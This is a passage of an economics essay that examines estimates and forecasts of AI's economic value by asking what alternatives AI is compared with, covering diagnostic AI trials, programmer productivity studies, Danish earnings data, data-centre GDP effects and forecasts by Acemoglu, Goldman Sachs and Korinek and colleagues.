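In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines in general, with no special effort on the tasks that limit output. Coey objects that there would be "intense economic incentives" to work on exactly those tasks. Hulten's theorem explains these incentives. Once firms do eight times as much paperwork, it takes only 3% of spending, so a further 1% gain in its productivity raises output by 0.03%. A 1% gain in everything else raises output by 0.97%, about 32 times as much.

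The same incentive should apply to investment in equipment. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as they collect data from doing it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

The strongest reply is that inventors have had this incentive for well over a century, since anyone who could replace expensive workers with a cheaper machine stood to make a fortune. The historical rate of automation, about 2% of remaining tasks a year, already reflects their search for the most profitable tasks to automate. Some tasks have long been hard to automate despite heavy investment. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, a US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

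Coey's objection is more convincing if AI makes research more productive. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments, which would make the past rate a poor guide. Coey was responding to an earlier version of the model, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. The faster simulation in the March version partly answers the objection because it assumes a clear break with the past, but it still spreads new ideas across all tasks.

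### AI that improves AI

Coey also points out that the model doesn't treat AI research separately. AI systems that design better AI systems could improve much faster than the economy that pays for them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when such progress would speed up without additional researchers or computing power.

Their condition compares the percentage growth in efficiency with the percentage growth in the yearly gain. Suppose better algorithms make AI training 10% more efficient in a year. The next year's absolute gain may be larger, because earlier discoveries can help with later ones and more capable AI can do more of the research. If that gain is 8% larger, it has grown by less than efficiency itself, so the percentage rate of progress falls. If it is 12% larger, the rate rises, and each round of research speeds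 up the next.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for how capable AI models are. To reach that point, each one-point rise in the index would need to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents became available, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The calculation is rough, and they think the gain has been rising, so the result does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

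AI research has slow tasks too. Researchers need computers to run experiments, and a better model may not make up for a shortage of computers. Human judgement or good data could also run short. Economists disagree about whether such bottlenecks must prevent runaway growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses work in which the hardest tasks keep growth bounded, and contrasts it with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

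Even if AI research accelerated, the rest of the economy might gain little at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, such as finding better algorithms, and the broad abilities that most work requires. An AI that rapidly improved only at research and paperwork would help the economy in the table reach an output of 125 sooner, but would not raise it above that. Raising output further would require ways to improve the other 80%.

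### Robots and the limits after human labour

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at every such task that growth depends on. McCluskey thinks robots' software can already learn well enough and that the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. The economy would then be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation.

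McCluskey argues that the historical trend is misleading because AI that can learn many different tasks is too recent to have affected it much. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023. McCluskey's criticism of the slower simulation is fair, because a trend in machines that each did one job may be of little use in predicting the effects of machines that can learn any job.

Much of this dispute is about when growth would explode, since it also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything. This focus on timing may be unusual, because Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

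Coey suggests that the model include "digital workers," which companies could create much faster than the human population grows. But these workers would relieve shortages only in tasks they can do, and no number of AI programmers can rewire a house. McCluskey's forecast therefore depends on companies building enough capable robots, as well as on capable software.

McCluskey thinks the elasticity stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output, but it still matters for any other input that stays scarce. McCluskey expects energy to be one of the next limits, and Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Suppose robots do all the work, but the energy supply grows by only 10% a year and nobody finds a way to use less energy per unit of output. With an elasticity below one, output cannot keep growing by 30% a year, because it would soon need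 more energy than there is. It could still grow by about 10% a year, five times the growth rate of American output per person since 1870.

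## What measurements of AI's effects compare it with

Researchers can measure what AI adds today, though nobody can yet check a simulation of growth in 2040. They compare people who use AI with people who use something else, so the result depends on what the second group uses. Likewise, the parcel service saved far more when compared with a messenger on foot than when compared with the old carriers.

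### Doctors with and without reference books

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study comparing MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses illnesses, with a group of doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

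*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 hard cases, each of which starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model holds the full case file and reveals a fact only when the doctor or AI asks for it. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the model makes up a plausible result. A second model then marks the diagnosis as correct if it would lead to roughly the right treatment.

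In that earlier version of the study, doctors scored 20%. They had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In Microsoft's 2026 study, doctors scored 22% without textbooks and online references and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

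| Cases | Alternative to MAI-DxO | MAI-DxO | Alternative | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | Generalist without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Very hard | Generalist with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency | Doctor | 80% | 47% | 33 points |
| Very hard, 2025 study | OpenAI's o3 model by itself | 85.5% | 78.6% | 7 points |

The last row matters to a hospital that could use an ordinary AI model instead of MAI-DxO, which makes an existing model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom objects to expensive tests. In the 2025 study, o3 alone used $7,850 of visits and tests per case, while a lower-cost version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% for $2,397. The human doctors spent $2,963. The system's main advantage was accuracy over the doctors and lower cost than o3.

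The study did not include specialists, although a generalist stumped by a case this hard would normally call one. If a team of specialists got 70% of the cases right, the AI's lead would be 13 points instead of 47. Nobody has measured how such a team would score, but it could do well with enough time. Somebody eventually diagnosed all 304 patients, since the study had correct answers to mark against. Those diagnoses may have taken weeks and many tests, and some may have come too late for the patient. In a good hospital, the AI's main benefit might therefore be a faster or cheaper diagnosis.

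In a town with no specialist, it is fair to compare the AI with a generalist who has a textbook, and some patients have no doctor at all. The same AI could therefore be worth far more in one place than in another, as railways were. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital that will compare the AI's assessments of real patients with those of the patients' doctors.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

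METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials that compare programmers with themselves (METR, 2026). In the first, in early 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The trial therefore compared work done with AI to similar work the same person did without it.

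Programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Fortune reported that they had expected AI to make them faster. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the alternative to the AI of early 2025 was unusually good, because these programmers were experts working on code they already knew well.

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

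METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the programmer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

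The refusals suggest that programmers value AI, but they do not show how much more work it lets them do. People can like a tool that does not make them faster, and one of the original programmers was reluctant to return because "I really like using AI!" The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150, which probably put some people off.

AI also changes which tasks programmers choose. A programmer might use it to do a task in two hours that would otherwise take 20. This saves 18 hours if the programmer would have done the task anyway, but the gain is smaller if they would have skipped it because it was not worth 20 hours of work. The same problem arises with the customers who would not have sent a parcel at the old price.

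Judging by the two trials, AI was probably speeding up these programmers by late 2025, but nobody knows by how much. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the speedup is probably larger today. It will also be harder to measure this way, because fewer programmers will agree to work without AI as it improves. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

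### Danish workers who use chatbots

Faster work does not necessarily lead to higher pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares how the earnings of chatbot users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT's launch. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development.

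They found no difference in earnings or hours two years after the launch. The data ruled out an average effect of more than 2% on either, and the result held even for people who used chatbots every day. The first version of the paper had ruled out effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The data in the latest version still end in December 2024, so they don't cover the AI agents that came later.

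Many of these workers did save time. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. These are the workers' own estimates, and the first programming trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. If they are roughly right, what workers did with the saved time matters.

Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, so the value of an hour saved is the value of whatever the worker does next. Some of that work exists only because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. If a clerk saves an hour drafting letters but spends 20 minutes checking them for mistakes, the net saving is 40 minutes.

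Earnings might also stay the same for other reasons, even if workers produce more. An employer may keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Pay may also depend on what everyone in an occupation can do. If chatbots raised or lowered the pay of all accountants equally, a comparison between accountants who use them and accountants who do not would show no effect. In Kerala, crews without phones also gained when other crews bought them, and Jensen could detect this only because some parts of the coast had no phones at all.

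The choice of comparison matters even more when measuring AI's effect on jobs. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, in both Denmark and the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces within the exposed occupations and found that young workers' employment had fallen no faster where employers encouraged chatbot use. Someone who only compared exposed occupations with others might attribute the whole decline to AI.

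This is good evidence that employers were not replacing young staff with chatbots on a large scale by the end of 2024. It does not rule out every effect of AI. A firm without chatbots might stop hiring because it has lost customers to a competitor that uses them, or because its managers expect to need fewer people soon.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Too few users moved to affect the average. AI may have helped them get better jobs, but ambitious people may also be quicker to try new tools and to look for new work.

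### What users would want in return for giving up AI

Surveys of consumer surplus leave respondents to compare a technology with whatever they would use without it. In the American survey of March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50 to go without all AI tools for a month. The figure should be much lower for giving up only ChatGPT, because users could switch to Claude.

Suppose all the tools are free and a user gets $50 of benefit a month from the best chatbot. An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run.

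| What the user gives up | What the user turns to | Benefit that remains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best chatbot | The second-best chatbot | $48 | $2 |
| Both of these chatbots | An open-weight model | $45 | $5 |
| All AI tools | A search engine | $20 | $30 |
| All AI tools and search engines | Books and colleagues | $5 | $45 |

Each of the four losses is the correct answer to a different question. Together they also show why adding up the values of individual products doesn't give the value of AI. This user would lose nothing by giving up only the second-best chatbot or only the open-weight model, so the three products' separate values add up to $2, while AI as a whole is worth $30.

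Even a question about all AI tools leaves some doubt about the alternative, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results, and respondents might differ on whether this counts as an AI tool. People could also put off some of the work they would have done with AI until the month is over, which would make their answers too low as a guide to a year without it.

Each respondent also imagines giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might ask for a lot of money because she fears falling behind classmates who still have a chatbot, but she would not have that fear if the whole class gave it up. Another student might ask for very little because a friend could look things up for him with AI. The answers may therefore add up to more or less than people would lose if AI disappeared for everyone.

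### Why data centres add less to GDP than they cost

Many claims about AI's effect on the American economy compare the actual economy with one that lacks AI spending but is otherwise the same. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman warned that this does not mean the economy would hardly have grown without AI. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. Furman's very rough guess was that this could have replaced about half of the growth that came from AI.

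The November 2026 estimate that data centre construction had raised GDP by about 0.3% compares the actual economy with a simulated one in which spending on data centres and their equipment stayed on its 2015–22 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP.

Most of the difference between 1.3% and 0.3% comes from imports. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract $1 million for the import. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Asia make most of them. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes to imports (about 90% for computers and 10% for construction), which leaves a quarter of 1.3%, or about 0.3%.

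The American part of the spending also has knock-on effects, which seem to roughly cancel out in the model. Builders and engineers spend their extra wages, which raises GDP. But the economy was already close to full employment, so it had few idle workers to build the data centres. In the model, the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as house building.

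Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22% and office construction by 13%. AI may not have caused all of this, since builders might have put up fewer offices anyway. But if an electrician wires a data centre instead of a factory, the country gains only the difference in value between the two.

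An estimate by Federal Reserve economists looks larger. They estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts had subtracted 0.45 points. Because 0.73 points is an annual rate, AI spending raised GDP by about 0.18% in that quarter, which is still more than half of what the simulation finds for over two years. The Federal Reserve's figure includes software and power equipment, and it adds up spending without accounting for what Americans would have built instead.

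The effect of construction on GDP also lasts only as long as the construction continues. If spending stayed at 1.6% of GDP above its old trend, the simulated gain would level off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028.

Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone ever switches it on. AI's usefulness should appear in productivity instead, but comparing productivity before and after chatbots arrived can also mislead. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes were probably already at work before generative AI spread.

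### When another model is nearly as good

AI models are close substitutes for one another. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses benchmark scores to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the company that owns them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models that the public could use. By this measure, if all the closed models disappeared that day, users would still have AI about as good as the best available in early September.

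For most users this would be a small loss compared with losing AI altogether, though it would be larger for work that only the newest models can do. The gap also differs by subject. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Three months of progress may also be worth more when models are improving quickly.

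The three-month gap describes what would happen if closed models vanished now, not if they had never existed. The makers of open-weight models learn from the successes of closed ones, and competition gives them a reason to hurry, so without closed models, the open-weight models of December 2026 might have been much worse. Closed models as a group may therefore have added more than three months of progress, even though any one of them is easy to replace.

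### A proof with no old price

At the other extreme, AI has helped produce results that nobody could have bought before at any price. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

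The social saving formula requires an old unit cost, which does not exist here. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and nobody knows how many more years they would have needed, so the cost of that work is unknown. The method for new goods such as voicemail does not help either, because nobody has to buy a published proof.

A prize gives a rough idea of what someone would pay for a result. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000. The amount is a poor measure of the proof's value to everyone else, and the institute also wanted to draw attention to mathematics.

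A better measure is how much earlier the proof arrived, since the alternative to having it in 2026 was to wait. Suppose the proof is worth $10 million a year to mathematicians and others, and that people without AI would have found it in 2076. AI then contributed 50 years of benefits, worth $500 million if we ignore interest. But if another company's model would have found the proof three months later, Claude itself contributed only $2.5 million. So even when nothing can substitute for AI in producing a result, another model may be a close substitute for the one that found it.

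The yearly value depends on what people did without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof changes a great deal for mathematicians because it establishes the many theorems they had published that assumed the hypothesis. In practical uses, people often had a good alternative already. For example, the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, as Rubinstein (2026) confirms in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that, if this version is true, a certain fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake. But programmers could already repeat a randomised form of the test to make the chance of a mistake as small as they liked.

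## Which AI forecasts leave out substitutes

Anyone who forecasts AI's effect on the economy also has to compare AI with its alternatives, which are harder to judge because they lie in the future. Forecasts differ widely. Acemoglu (2024) estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that AI will raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. In one scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030.

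Six questions about a forecast's method are more useful than its size for judging whether it allows for substitutes, because estimates of any size can include or ignore them. Does the forecast compare AI with what would otherwise do the work, including better ordinary software and workers abroad? Does it count AI's own costs and errors against the savings? Does it account for how many people will use AI, and by when? Does it allow for other tasks that limit the gain? Does it subtract what the same capital and labour would have produced elsewhere? Does it include new products, faster research and gains from larger scale? Ignoring any of the first five usually makes a forecast too high, and ignoring the last usually makes it too low.

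### The forecasts of 2023

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Using a database that describes the work in over 900 American occupations, they judged that AI could do 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They ruled out jobs that are mostly physical or outdoors.

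By this count, a quarter of American work was *exposed*, meaning AI could do it or speed it up, whether or not anyone used AI for it. They estimated that AI could raise annual growth in output per worker by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years, which would leave output per worker about 15% higher than without AI.

The estimate that a quarter of work is exposed to AI covers the work people do now. Ordinary software would probably have taken over some of that work within ten years, and the estimate does not separate out that part. The bank's economists did consider adoption. Their ten-year period begins only after AI is in widespread use, and they said the timing was hard to predict.

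The limit on difficulty now looks much too low for many kinds of desk work, but firms have adopted AI more slowly than its abilities allow. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for about a tenth of the work it affected, so the ten years may have barely begun.

Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* starts from the same quarter of tasks but puts the boost to American growth at only 0.4 percentage points by 2034. This forecast is for particular calendar years, while the other covers the decade after widespread adoption, so they conflict less than they seem to. Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025* also explains that firms would first have to make large complementary investments in equipment, software and skills.

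In June 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy across 63 uses. Thompson (2023) quotes this figure in a list of economic studies. Acemoglu cites another McKinsey estimate, that AI and other automation technologies could together raise growth in advanced economies by up to 1.5–3.4 percentage points a year.

That second figure combines AI with some of its substitutes, so it includes any office task that ordinary software would have automated without AI. McKinsey estimated the contribution of generative AI alone at only 0.1–0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

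### How Acemoglu gets 0.66%

Acemoglu's calculation multiplies three numbers:

rise in TFP = exposed share of work × share profitable to automate × cost saving

The exposed share, 20%, comes from a study that rated how much of each occupation's work AI could do. The second number, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would cost more than it saved in the other 77% of exposed tasks. The third is based on two experiments in which AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, Acemoglu converts this to a 14.4% saving in total costs. The result is 20% × 23% × 14.4%, or 0.66%.

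The experiments compared people who used AI with people who did similar work without it, using their ordinary tools. The 27% saving therefore already accounts for the substitutes that existed at the time, but not for how much those substitutes would have improved over the next ten years.

If a quarter of the saving would have come from better ordinary software anyway, the result changes little, as the first two rows of the table show. The other rows use invented numbers for a scenario where AI affects half of all work, is profitable for four-fifths of that work, and eventually cuts costs by 30%.

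| Assumptions | Exposed | Profitable | Saving | Rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| A quarter credited to other software | 20% | 23% | 10.8% | 0.50% |
| Much wider use | 50% | 80% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Much wider use and larger savings | 50% | 80% | 30% | 12% |
| The same, with a quarter credited to other software | 50% | 80% | 22.5% | 9% |

Crediting other software with a quarter of the saving cuts any forecast gain by a quarter. But wider use and larger savings multiply the gain by 18, from 0.66% to 12%, and other software would have to account for about 94% of the saving to reverse that increase. Substitutes therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement between low and high forecasts. The 12% is a rougher estimate than the 0.66% because the formula is exact only for small changes.

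A quarter seems generous for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines historically took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, or 18% in a decade. Those machines would not have saved much on the tasks they had only just taken over, since firms tend to switch when a machine costs about as much as a worker. A quarter may be too small for office work, where ordinary software was probably improving faster than average.

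Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn. If 27% of the exposed tasks are harder and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the gain falls to 0.53%. Including a more favourable experiment with programmers, or cheaper chips, raises the estimate to around 0.9%.

The effect on GDP, about 0.9–1.6%, is larger than the effect on TFP because firms also invest more. But Acemoglu points out that people consume less to fund this extra investment, so it does not make them better off in the way higher TFP does. The social saving leaves out the ordinary return on the parcel carriers' vans and sorting machines for a similar reason.

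### How the low estimate has held up

The 23% is probably the weakest of the three numbers. A shop that wants a computer vision system may have to pay for one designed around its own products, whereas millions of people can share the same chatbot. AI has also become cheaper to develop. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. That figure covers training AI rather than using it, but lower costs for either should make more tasks profitable to automate.

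Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of the work people do, that people use it for a tenth of that work, and that it cuts the cost by 26–36%. Their version of the formula then gives a rough estimate of a 0.25–0.4% rise in TFP, already about half the maximum Acemoglu expected over ten years. The inputs come from patterns of use, surveys and trials, not from measured productivity, so the estimate is a reason to doubt Acemoglu's maximum but does not show that AI has exceeded it.

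*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique published on a discussion forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could change it. Acemoglu openly set two of these aside. He excluded faster scientific research because he thought it unlikely to produce advances on a large enough scale within ten years, and he excluded AI that improves tasks machines already do because generative AI mostly affects different tasks.

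The objection about research has become stronger since AI began to prove famous mathematical conjectures, although a proof can take a long time to affect GDP, if it ever does. The other omission could also matter a lot, because in Jones and Tonetti's account of American growth, most of the gain came from machines getting better at tasks they had already taken over.

### Other estimates and other inputs

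In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula. Their median estimate was an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's yearly figure. They also estimated 0.8–1.3 points by assuming that AI would match the productivity booms that came with electricity and computers. This method may credit a technology with growth that had other causes. For example, higher wages and the end of mass immigration probably also contributed to the boom of the 1920s.

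Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. They modelled how quickly firms might adopt AI and how slow-growing industries might hold back overall growth. Their estimate is several times Acemoglu's even though they accounted for both limits, so higher forecasts are not necessarily less careful.

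Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Such a threshold can understate or overstate exposure. If AI could do 40% of every job, no job would count as exposed, and if it could do 60% of every job, all would. Hatzius and colleagues found a quarter of American work exposed, but only 7% of employment was in jobs above a similar halfway mark.

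Anthropic reached a higher figure in 2025 using conversations with its AI, Claude. It estimated that Claude cut the time a task took by about 80%, and calculated that this could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker for a decade if AI use became universal.

An 80% saving is far larger than the 26–36% that Korinek and colleagues take from trials and leading firms. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, as did the programmers who kept such tasks out of METR's trial. Conversations also usually end before the user has finished checking and using the answer. If the savings were 26–36% and everything else stayed the same, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.3–0.5.

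### Three paths to 2030

Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, published their scenarios in September 2026 through Anthropic's research institute. They aim to show what different beliefs about AI would mean for the economy, and they do not say how likely each scenario is. All three scenarios start from the same share of work affected and the same level of use in mid-2026, and they diverge mostly after 2027.

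| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
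| GDP growth in the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, AI helps with or takes over 12% of people's work (30% × 40%). On that work it makes labour or machines 57% more productive (0.45 in the model's logarithmic units). Labour accounts for 60% of costs, so TFP rises by roughly 3% (12% × 0.45 × 60%).

GDP rises by much more than that because firms also buy computers and other equipment to do the automated work, which makes the capital stock 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital earned 40% of income before AI, the extra equipment would cost about 5.5% of GDP a year at the old rate of return. Subtracting this cost reduces the gain from 8.3% of GDP to about 2.8%. The same subtraction reduces the gain from 1.6% to 0.7% in the modest scenario and from 32% to about 10% in the extreme one.

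The smaller figures are closer to a social saving because people could have spent or invested the money elsewhere. A government predicting its tax revenue should use the GDP figures, but those figures exaggerate how much better off AI would make the country.

### What happens on the path without AI

The alternative in these scenarios is an economy without AI that grows by 2% a year. The labour force grows by 0.33% a year, and new ideas make workers 1.67% more productive each year at every task. By the start of 2030, this economy is 12.7% larger than in 2024.

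The comparison therefore already includes some improvement in ordinary software, but the model spreads it evenly across occupations, so electricians improve as fast as accountants. In the model, AI affects only *cognitive occupations*, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs. Software might have improved those much faster than the rest. The model also doesn't include offshore workers separately. They could matter for the same jobs, because a company can send bookkeeping abroad more easily than plumbing.

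Suppose better software and offshore workers would have made the affected work 3% more productive each year, instead of 1.67%. Over six years, this would reduce AI's advantage in the substantial scenario from 0.45 to about 0.37, and AI would raise TFP by 2.7% instead of 3.2%. Substitutes take away a larger share of the gain when AI's advantage over them is smaller. In the modest scenario, that advantage would fall from 0.30 to 0.22, removing more than a quarter of the gain.

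The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and put the answers into the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### How three forecasts answer the six questions

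| Question | Hatzius and colleagues | Acemoglu | Korinek and colleagues | If left out, the forecast is usually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would do the work without AI? | People, as they do now | People with the tools of the time | People who improve by 1.67% a year | Too high |
| Is the saving net of AI's costs and errors? | Output per worker does not subtract the cost of equipment | Excludes tasks where AI costs more than it saves | Uses overall gains from trials and leading firms | Too high |
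| Is adoption modelled? | The ten years start after widespread adoption | One share for the whole decade | Rises over time | Too high for a given year |
| Do other tasks limit the gain? | Excludes physical and outdoor work | AI's effect depends on its share of costs | Yes, with an elasticity of 0.5 | Too high |
| Are diverted capital and labour subtracted? | Expects new jobs for displaced workers | Notes that extra investment reduces consumption | Capital becomes more expensive and displaced workers search for jobs, but GDP includes the extra capital | Too high |
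| Are new products, scale and research included? | Includes new jobs | Estimates harmful new products separately and sets research aside | Slightly faster research, but no advances in robots | Too low |

All three start from the work people do today, though none treats it as the only limit on what AI could be worth. This starting point suits a forecast for the next few years better than one for the next few decades. In a few decades, much of AI's value may come from things that nobody does today, just as Sears built a business that canals could not have supported.

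New products can make people worse off. Acemoglu gives the example of social media, citing a study in which many users said they would prefer that nobody used it, themselves included. He calculates that it brings in about $53 per user each month but makes people worse off by about $19. In a speculative extension of this calculation, AI could raise GDP by 2% while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. A forecast that leaves out new products can therefore overstate welfare even when it understates GDP.

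### When the alternative is a person

There is a serious case for discounting AI's impact only slightly for existing substitutes. People still do most of the work that AI takes over, even though firms have had office software and offshore workers for decades. A firm that still pays a lawyer $200 to review a contract has presumably found the cheaper options unsatisfactory. The $200 therefore already reflects the substitutes on sale today, and a forecaster needs to subtract only their future improvement.

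Workers are also in limited supply. Fogel could imagine 5,000 miles of new canals, but nobody can quickly produce millions of experienced lawyers and engineers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI is doing or assisting with 30% of people's work by 2030. At the 0.33% annual growth they assume, the American labour force would take about 80 years to grow by 30%.

Suppose a company pays lawyers $200 per contract to review 1,000 contracts a year, and an equally reliable AI can do it for $10. If the company reviews the same contracts as before, it saves $190,000 a year. But at $10 it might review 20,000, including many small ones that nobody used to check. The social saving, which counts $190 for each of the 20,000 contracts, would be $3.8 million. With a price elasticity of −1, which fits these numbers, the true gain is only about $600,000, though that is still about three times the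 saving on the original contracts.

Now suppose that without AI, a firm abroad would soon have offered the same review for $100. The table shows how much this reduces the gain from AI, assuming the same price elasticity.

| Price of a review by AI | Gain if the alternative costs $200 | Gain if it would have fallen to $100 | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $599,000 | $461,000 | 23% |
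| $90 | $160,000 | $21,000 | 87% |

If AI costs $10, the case against discounting is mostly right, because even a competitor that halves the old price takes away less than a quarter of the gain. If AI costs $90, the cheaper competitor takes away nearly all of the gain.

The argument therefore depends on AI becoming far cheaper than people, including the cost of supervising it and correcting its mistakes. The trials behind the 2026 scenarios do not show this yet. They found savings of 26–36%, which is closer to an AI that costs $130–150 a contract. Even the extreme scenario assumes a saving of only 55% by 2030. AI already saves much more than that on some tasks, but those tasks are not typical of the work people use it for.

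AI may also lower the price of its alternative, as railroads did when they weakened the bargaining power of dock workers. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI. Comparing the cost of AI with the cost of lawyers in 2030 would then understate how much AI had saved employers, because AI would also have lowered the lawyers' wages.

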